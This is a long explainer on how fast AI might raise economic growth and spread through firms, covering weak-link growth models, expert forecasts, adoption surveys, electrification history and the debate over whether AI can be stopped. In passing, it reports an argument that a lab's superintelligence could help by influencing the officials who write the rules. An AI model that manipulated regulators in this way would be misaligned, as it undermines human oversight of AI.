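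*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) weighs the argument against nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. It concludes that the objections don't decisively rule out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident it will happen. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns the argument into an online simulation that links the growth of computing power to the automation of tasks, and automation to investment and economic growth. Anyone can run it and change the assumptions.

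### Weak links

Economists' main objection is that production depends on many tasks at once, and AI may not be able to do all of them. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones accepted that growth could explode if AI automated the production of all goods and ideas, but thought that bottlenecks might prevent it. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

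For example, an economy might have ten equally important tasks, each done by one worker who produces one unit. Total output is the harmonic mean of the ten quantities, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/quantity for each task. At the start, that is 10 ÷ 10, or 1. AI then makes the output of five tasks unlimited, so those tasks add nothing to the sum. Total output only doubles, to 10 ÷ 5, or 2, even though half the tasks are now infinitely productive.

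This calculation assumes that the five displaced workers stay where they were. If they move to the other five tasks, each of those tasks has two workers and produces two units, so the sum falls to 2.5 and output rises to 4. If AI makes nine tasks free, output is 10 when the displaced workers stay where they were and 100 when they all move to the tenth task.

If these changes took 24 years, a fourfold rise would mean growth of about 6% a year, and a hundredfold rise about 21%. Weak links delay most of the gain until AI can do nearly everything, but they do not by themselves keep growth low. The gain also depends on whether displaced workers can do the remaining work. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He adds that weak links could bring harm sooner than benefit,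 because someone who uses AI to damage one link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the American economy. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so under the harmonic mean, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. In most of their work, they assume that a shortage of one task holds back the others even more than the harmonic mean implies. On that assumption, doing a third of the economy's work for free, roughly the share they attribute to cognitive labour, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. This calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out whatever displaced office workers would go on to produce.

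Their full model includes the feedback loop. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They ran it at two speeds:

- **Machines improve as they have across American business since 1950.** On any given task, machines gain 3.6 percentage points a year on workers. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 incomes are just 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration.
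- **Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry.** They gain 9.5 points a year on workers. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

Income can't really become infinite, but the date when it does so in the model shows how long weak links can delay explosive growth. In a simplified version of the model, income becomes infinite 23 years after the 2020 starting point, while in the full version it takes about 40 years. If people must do 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They suggest that such tasks might include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

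History supports the slower case. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. So automation has driven growth for decades without making it explosive. But their evidence on how fast firms automated is weak. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in various years. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over workers across American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

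### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years, according to Karger and colleagues. Total factor productivity growth is the part of economic growth that does not come from using more workers or machines.

Acemoglu estimates which tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. For example, if AI cut the cost of tasks worth 5% of GDP by 14%, productivity would rise by 0.7%, or 0.07 points a year over a decade. His estimate is low because he judged that most tasks exposed to AI were worth little or that AI could not yet do them reliably. It also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research, which the explosive-growth argument depends on.

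Other economists have since produced higher and lower figures by similar accounting or with larger models:

| Estimate | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | less than 0.04 points in the long run |
| Acemoglu (2024) | about 0.07 points |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 0.5 to 1.3 points |

Aghion and Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's choices of data. Their estimates of AI's effect on growth vary with how quickly firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Even the highest estimate would raise American growth from its average of 2.4% over the past five years to less than 4%.

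Aghion and Bunel started from tasks that GPT-4, released in 2023, could perform, and AI models can now do much more. The savings have been slower to appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, though, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. This is nearly half a percentage point a year, about seven times Acemoglu's estimate.

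### Does AI research already sustain its own acceleration?

If AI began to speed up its own development, a list of the tasks it can do today would soon be out of date. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors studied how close this is. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms would produce more capable models, which would in turn speed up research on algorithms.

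One estimate of when AI progress could sustain itself, with better AI speeding up the research that improves it, measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, so 1% more effort seems to yield about 1% more efficiency. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more efficiency, which means about 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

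The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each extra point leads to a little over half a point more, which in turn leads to about a third of a point, so the effect dies away.

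Both the 9% and the threshold are uncertain. The 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably growing. If productivity doubled over the last five of the 16 points, the recent rate was already 15%. The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. Using the highest, tenfold a year instead of threefold, and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, in which case the loop would already be sustaining itself.

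Other errors would change the result in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Faster engineering also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. And research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to its own AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If results have not kept pace, each unit of effort achieves less than the calculation assumes.

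Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for most of the economy. Much of AI research consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. AI could improve quickly at these and at mathematics but slowly at messier work. Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two costly processes and AI helps improve only one of them. Once that process is cheap, the other becomes a weak link that accounts for nearly all the cost, and progress stalls.

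In a slower feedback loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening at AI companies, although investors still finance much of the spending. They did not calibrate a model that includes this loop, so the 15% threshold does not account for it.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. The respondents gave one forecast based on everything they believed and another for the Institute's rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030. These are the median forecasts that Karger and colleagues report for average growth in 2045–2049, with the median 10th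 and 90th percentiles in brackets:

| Group | Overall forecast | Forecast if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

The economists' 2.5% forecast is well above the two long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, which are 1.3% and 1.6%. Still, few economists expect anything like explosive growth. The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, and even in that scenario their median forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. The Forecasting Research Institute compares that gap to the growth of the American economy since 2016.

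When explaining their forecasts, economists most often mentioned how long firms take to adopt a technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. The economists also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and limits on the supply of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress would itself hold output down if many people left the workforce or society became unstable.

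Their forecast of 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario is still surprisingly low. That scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory, so it removes many of the physical weak links as well as the mental ones. AI only has to match human workers on cost, so firms would have less reason to switch than in the ten-task example, where AI labour is free. But the forecast is for growth 15 to 20 years later, when AI would presumably be much cheaper. For growth to be only 3.5% by then, adoption would have to be very slow or bottlenecks would have to last for decades.

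### The assumptions behind the spread

Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay on Jones and Tonetti's work, attributes the gap between the two camps largely to weak links.

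One assumption about weak links is how much a shortage of one task holds back the rest. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is lower when other tasks do less to make up for the shortage. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti generally use 0.3. In the ten-task economy, if all the displaced workers move, the choice of elasticity changes the rise in output enormously:

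| Elasticity | Half the tasks free | 90% of the tasks free |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 10,000 times |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, a single free task would make output unlimited. Economists can estimate this elasticity only from past technologies, none of which automated such a wide range of work.

The assumption about whether people will always have to do some tasks also determines whether growth can ever explode, but it may matter little by 2050. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, the economy follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not AI can eventually do every task.

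The pace of automation matters more over that period. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but disagrees about how far growth will be constrained, and expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows for. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, and cites 13% for Jones's fastest scenario.

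Estimates that growth will stay near 2% a year are mostly based on the tasks that AI can do now or will soon be able to do, and they leave out any effect on research. For growth to reach 30% before 2050, AI would have to take over nearly all work, including research and manual labour. There would also have to be enough energy and chips to run it, and firms and governments would have to be willing to let it do the work.

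## How quickly does AI spread through workplaces and institutions?

Economists who expect AI to raise growth only modestly most often argue that firms adopt new technology slowly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a general account of AI around this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would change society over decades, even if models improved very quickly. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread much as other powerful technologies have. They still expect its effects to be profound, and compare it to electricity.

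### Four stages between a model and its effects

Theories of diffusion usually describe an S-curve. A few enthusiasts try a technology first, most people follow once they have seen it work for others, and the reluctant come last. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path into society into four stages, two of development and two of diffusion. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*:

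| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Products | An AI code editor | A model that scores well on tests may be too unreliable to sell |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn new skills and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations and laws have to change, often by agreement among many parties |

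Products take longest to develop where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each version could go beyond the last. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra separates two causes of such delays: developers have to wait for data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults.

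Adaptation is the least predictable stage. American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, though everyone involved can see the harm in the delay. Better AI would not remove an obstacle like that, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't think their argument depends on how fast the models improve. Even self-improving AI could spread only as fast as customers, regulators and courts allowed. They acknowledge in a footnote, however, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

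### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects AI to transform the world radically within ten years, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article by both teams. The project's detailed reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that adoption will be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals. The AI Futures Project answers that these examples show only how the most cautious institutions behave, and that the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A doctor can start using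 ChatGPT without the meetings, contract and training that a hospital needs before it can install a sepsis tool.

The two sides cite different figures for how many doctors use chatbots in clinical work. The AI Futures Project refers to a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys must have counted different things or reached different doctors, so neither figure is safe to use alone. Even the lower figure supports part of the AI Futures Project's case, because chatbots that give second opinions have entered medicine without any hospital deciding to buy them.

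The boldest adopters probably push others to adopt AI faster where competition is stronger. A software company that refuses to use AI may lose customers to one that uses it. A court or a state school has few rivals, so it can remain cautious for decades.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that most institutions matter little to its forecast, because its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation of their internal work and know how to use their own models. OpenAI's recent surge in computing for its own AI coding is the kind of adoption the scenario requires. The project argues that if these companies built superintelligence, it could help them overcome the other obstacles, for instance by influencing the officials who write the rules.

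Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the disagreement between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor to how far AI can advance inside a laboratory. In *AI 2027*, researchers develop superintelligence in a relatively isolated laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that each advance needs feedback from the use of earlier ones, so a laboratory cannot get far ahead of what its customers are using.

The AI Futures Project doubts that AI will always need so much feedback. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so decades of testing self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently present systems learn from data. This is a good argument that AI could learn faster, but regulators will probably still want evidence that a new driving system is safe, and it takes many miles of driving to measure how often rare accidents happen.

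Slow adoption also protects people less than it may seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A hospital might therefore face AI-assisted cyberattacks years before it has reorganised to benefit from AI.

### What happened with electric motors

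The usual precedent for slow adoption is the electrification of American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shaft and turn the whole shaft even when only a few machines were working.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor, so owners could place machines in the order the work required and switch them on separately. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) dates the move from shafts and belts to individual motors to between 1880 and 1930. In his account, the energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same workers and capital.

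According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only 3% of homes had electric lighting. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Factories were slow to switch mainly because owners could not profit by scrapping plants that still worked, according to a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster only after the First World War, as the new kind of factory spread. So about 40 years passed between the first use of electric power in industry and its main effect on productivity.

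If AI followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, its main effect would come in the early 2060s. But part of the delay was physical, because firms waited for old buildings to wear out. That hardly applies to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using ordinary software, because they run on computers that firms already own or rent.

Companies still need to reorganise to benefit from AI. A company that gives every employee an AI assistant but keeps the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions is like the factory owner who replaced only the steam engine. If an agent drafts a contract in a minute but a manager takes a week to approve it, the contract still takes a week. Narayanan and Kapoor think such cases are common. They argue that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of office work, and that regulation often slows the rest.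 In some fields, competition cancels out the gain. Two opposing law firms that can each produce ten times as many documents may take just as long to settle a case.

New firms can avoid some of this delay. A manufacturer who built a factory from scratch in 1910 had no old plant to protect. Similarly, a company founded in 2026 can divide work between people and AI agents from the start. Industries that are easy to enter should therefore change sooner than those where a newcomer needs a licence, a hospital or a public budget.

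Electrification is also only one precedent. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good one but would give equal weight to two other episodes. Productivity boomed after the Second World War without any radical new technology. The boom that computers brought in the 1990s ended disappointingly early, which suggests that a technology can spread widely and still raise productivity growth only briefly.

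### How many people and firms use AI

The best regular evidence on AI use by American firms comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample every two weeks. Its first figures were low, with 3.7% of firms using AI in autumn 2023, according to Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024). Much of the apparent jump in adoption in late 2025 came from a new survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, the Bureau began to ask about "any of its business functions", which also covers departments such as marketing or accounting.

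Individuals report much more use than firms do. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, sets the Census figures beside the Real-Time Population Survey, in which people describe their own use. The employment-weighted figure in this table comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, and the July figure from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis:

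| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | Autumn 2023 | 3.7% |
| The same | February 2024 | 5.4% |
| The same | June 2025 | about 9% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | Late 2025 | about 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Late 2025 | 32% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | July 2026 | about 22% |
| People using generative AI for their work | November 2025 | about 41% |

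In the 18% figure, a corner shop and a bank each count as one firm. When the Bureau weights firms by their number of employees, the figure rises to 32%, because large firms use AI more. That is still below the 41% of individuals who use it for work. If the surveys covered the same people, at least nine in every 100 would be using AI for work at firms that reported no use of it. The surveys cover different populations, so this number is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the AI Futures Project's claim that employees often adopt AI before their institutions do.

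Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well over short periods. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. Firms surveyed around the end of 2025 expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, close to the actual figure for July 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports expected use of 20% to 23% over the first months of 2026, so firms were planning steady growth.

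Consumer use has grown much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and Sam Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using it every week. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the first figure as a count of curious people trying a free website. They point out that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later, so its growth had slowed sharply. Altman's figure suggests that growth then sped up again, though these counts may not all define a user the same way.

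A better objection is that a weekly user might ask only one question, about a recipe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model overnight to hundreds of millions of people who may hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to switch people to such models automatically, and their use rose sharply. So this barrier, at least, came from the product's design, and OpenAI removed it with a single release.

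Time spent using AI is harder to inflate. Research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. The AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance, because people spend only minutes a week on Amazon and it has still changed retailing. Time is a poor measure for some decisions, but most work requires a person or a machine to put in hours.

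Consumers can adopt AI quickly while organisations change slowly. A person can start using a chatbot in an evening and stop the next day, but a company has to decide who may see which data and who answers for mistakes before it can give an agent part of its work. It may then have to redesign jobs around the agent. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI feels faster than earlier technologies partly because everyone gets each new capability at once. In the 1990s, people often waited years for computers and dial-up internet to get cheaper before buying them, and learned to use them at work or at a friend's house in the meantime.

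### Output, profits and jobs

If firms had begun to reorganise around AI, the effect should be visible in what they produce. Programmers took up AI early, so software is a good place to look. In work that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Writing code is only one step in making software, and people still have to decide what to build, check it and find users. The study may miss some of the benefit, because companies can also use AI to write internal tools they never release.

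Profits show a similar gap. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the history of electrification, when owners paid for motors long before they gained much from them. But profit can understate AI's benefit to society. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs by the same amount, competition may force them all to pass the whole saving on to customers through lower prices. McKinsey's figures also rely on what managers say about their own companies, and "any effect" could mean anything from a negligible change to a doubling of profit.

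The evidence on jobs is more disputed. In an August 2026 update of their Stanford research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. AI could plausibly affect young workers early, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anybody, and beginners often get the routine work that AI does best.

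However, something other than AI may have caused the gap between the two groups. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Both could have reduced hiring in some of the same occupations. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, points out that American unemployment is below 5% and that even some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation show rising employment and wages. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, and national totals could look healthy even if firms hired far fewer of them. But the totals do show that the rapid, general loss of office jobs that some AI executives have predicted has not happened so far.

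### The pace needed for 2050

The share of working hours that involve AI is a rough measure of its spread. That share was between 0.5% and 3.5% in 2024, and it would have to double every four to seven years to reach half by 2050. Electricity's share of factory power took about six years to double between 1899 and 1920. At that pace, AI would be involved in half of all working hours sometime between 2047 and 2064.

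Recent adoption by firms has been quicker. On the old Census question, use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, a rate that would double it in about 16 months. On the new question, use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, a rate that would double it in a little over two years. The share of firms using AI cannot keep doubling for long, and a firm counts as a user from its first small experiment. But if the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031.

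Even widespread use of this kind would not make society unrecognisable. If AI were involved in half of all working hours by 2050 and made those hours a quarter more productive, as it did in 2024, overall productivity would be about 12% higher, a gain of less than half a percentage point a year over 26 years. To transform society, AI would have to do whole jobs, in organisations rebuilt around it.

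Suppose this rebuilding takes 20 years, about as long as electric motors took to go from under 5% of factory power to half. AI able to do most work would have to be on sale by about 2030 for society to have changed by 2050. If the rebuilding took ten years, 2040 would be early enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century. If AGI arrived then, 20 years of rebuilding would put the transformation at around 2070.

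The two camps disagree about whether AI could speed up its own adoption. An AI system that could redesign a company, write its software and train its staff would remove some of the work that made earlier reorganisations slow, but it could not so easily replace the consent of employees, voters and courts. Even if AI spreads slowly, the world of 2050 could still be unfamiliar. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?* points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate a broad range of tasks and a growing part of many occupations. If that takes 25 years rather than 50, much of it would happen by 2050.

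## Why do some people argue that AI cannot be stopped?

Some people argue that AI cannot be stopped because somebody will develop it even if voters, courts and cautious employers slow its spread. Sam Altman expressed this view in 2019, when he told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". In Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that Altman was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

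The fact that a technology is possible doesn't mean it will be built, since people have never built most of the things they could. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a much fuller argument. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and Besiroglu and Erdil also wrote the 2023 review of explosive growth. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which can be blocked for a while but will still reach the bottom, rather than to a ship's captain who can choose a destination.

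### The argument from Mechanize's founders

The reasoning of Barnett and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one follows quickly, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have never met develop much the same technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
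4. A society can do without a technology that has good substitutes. It cannot do without one that offers a large, quick advantage available in no other way.
5. AI is a technology of that kind. A machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind.
6. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, because an assistant is useful only while a person is there to use it.

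If all this is true, somebody will build AI that can do every job, and people can only choose whether to speed up its development. This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Barnett and colleagues think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now.

Hardly anyone disputes that inventions depend on earlier ones, but this only limits what people can build next and usually leaves them several options. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the essay, gives the example of computer security, where nothing forces people to develop tools for attack before tools for defence.

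### What simultaneous invention shows

There is good evidence that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to make the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937, about a month apart. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that such coincidences are normal in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

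AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that some of the basic ideas behind neural networks could not have come until computing became cheap. He thinks they could not have come much later either, because any doctoral student could then have tried them.

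These cases show that inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never lived, Gray would have had a telephone ready. But the cases are much weaker evidence that a ban would fail, because nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray.

When many laboratories could invent a technology, closing one of them barely changes the chance that it gets invented, but restricting all of them can greatly reduce it. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of making a certain breakthrough in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 97%, and it is still 96% if one laboratory closes. But if governments restrict all ten so tightly that each has only a 0.1% chance, the combined chance falls to about 1%.

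The rule may not bind every laboratory. If nine comply and the tenth carries on as before, the chance of a breakthrough is about 31% a year, or 84% over five years. Whether any laboratory would carry on depends on politics and on how well governments can check compliance, and the history of the telephone doesn't help predict either.

Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out devices that several people could have built but nobody did. And inventors like Hall and Héroult shared the science of their time, so their inventions were not really independent, and supporting the argument requires evidence from societies that had no contact at all.

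### Societies that did without the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from his for over 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues point out that both civilisations had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials, standing armies and the concept of zero. They compare this to the eyes of octopuses and vertebrates, which evolved separately but are similar.

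Drago replies that isolated societies also differed in ways that are hard to explain if technology follows a fixed course. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a raised road more than 60 miles long but had no carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods rather than pull carts. He also notes that Greeks in the second century BC built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and that nobody made anything as complex until at least the 14th century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia.

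This is good evidence against the claim that every society develops the same technologies in the same order. It is weaker evidence that societies can choose to do without something valuable, because nobody knows whether the Aztecs considered carts and rejected them, or whether carts would have been much use on their terrain. The Aztec way of life ended soon after the Spanish arrived with horses, steel and guns. A determinist could say that a society can neglect a useful technology only until it meets another society that uses it.

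### When does an advantage become irresistible?

Barnett and colleagues accept that the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power and that no country has cloned people. They say that the United States had coal, oil and gas to use instead, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. So they claim only that people cannot forgo a technology that brings "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

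Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues have changed their claim. They first said that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but later said this only of technologies that give a decisive advantage. That's true, but the narrower claim would be enough for their argument about AI. However, most of their evidence was for the broader claim. Aluminium and telephones show that inventions appear once the conditions are in place, and the Aztecs' tax officials show that societies develop similar institutions, but neither shows what happens when governments try to prevent a technology that gives a decisive advantage. For that, Barnett and colleagues rely on a few failed attempts at control, such as the American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s.

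Drago also calls the position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people built had a decisive advantage and any technology people held back did not. The criticism is fair, since the essay gives no measure of "quick" or "overwhelming". Somebody could still test the idea by first setting thresholds, such as a given gain in output or military strength within ten years, and then counting how often societies had held back technologies that met them, which Barnett and colleagues did not do.

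It is also not obvious that AI will bring an advantage quickly. If it spreads as slowly as electric motors did, a country that held back for ten years might lose little, and AI would resemble cloning in the way that Barnett and colleagues consider decisive. Eisikovits (2024) argued in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that nobody had yet shown that AI made firms significantly more productive, so businesses did not need to adopt it. He was judging the AI of 2024, and he found the military case for keeping up much stronger. The pressure to keep up is therefore likely to be greatest on armies and AI companies, which matter most to whether development continues.

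Whether a technology has substitutes can also change. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels cheaply, but governments and investors funded wind and solar power while they were still uncompetitive, and Drago says they now compete on cost. He would like people to take the same approach to developing AI that assists workers, and Prospect lists the choice between AGI and tools for people as the first of four that society faces. Dafoe is less confident that anyone can redirect technology deliberately, because they would have to find two routes that could both work and predict where each would lead, and he considers both tasks very hard.

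### Competition between states

None of this explains why governments could not agree to hold AI back. Barnett and colleagues say that a country without AI would fall behind, but do not explain how that pressure works. Dafoe tried to explain it as an academic studying technological determinism, before he joined Google DeepMind.

Some earlier determinists wrote about technology as if it had a will of its own. Lewis Mumford called it "the Machine", and Langdon Winner described it as autonomous. Later scholars, the social constructivists, replied that anyone who studies an invention closely finds only people making decisions, often without knowing where they will lead. In Obsolete, Lovely similarly argues that AI, like other technology, comes from deliberate human choices, and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before.

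Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that each side describes what it can see from where it stands. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Those who look at ripples correctly explain them by wind or thrown stones, but the tides still follow the Moon. He thinks military and economic competition plays the Moon's role in history. A new technology "merely opens the door", and competition then forces people through it. A group can ignore an invention until another group uses it to gain an advantage. The first group must then adopt it too or lose its resources to the other. Constructivists rarely see this happen because wars are rare and people usually adapt to a threat before anyone attacks.

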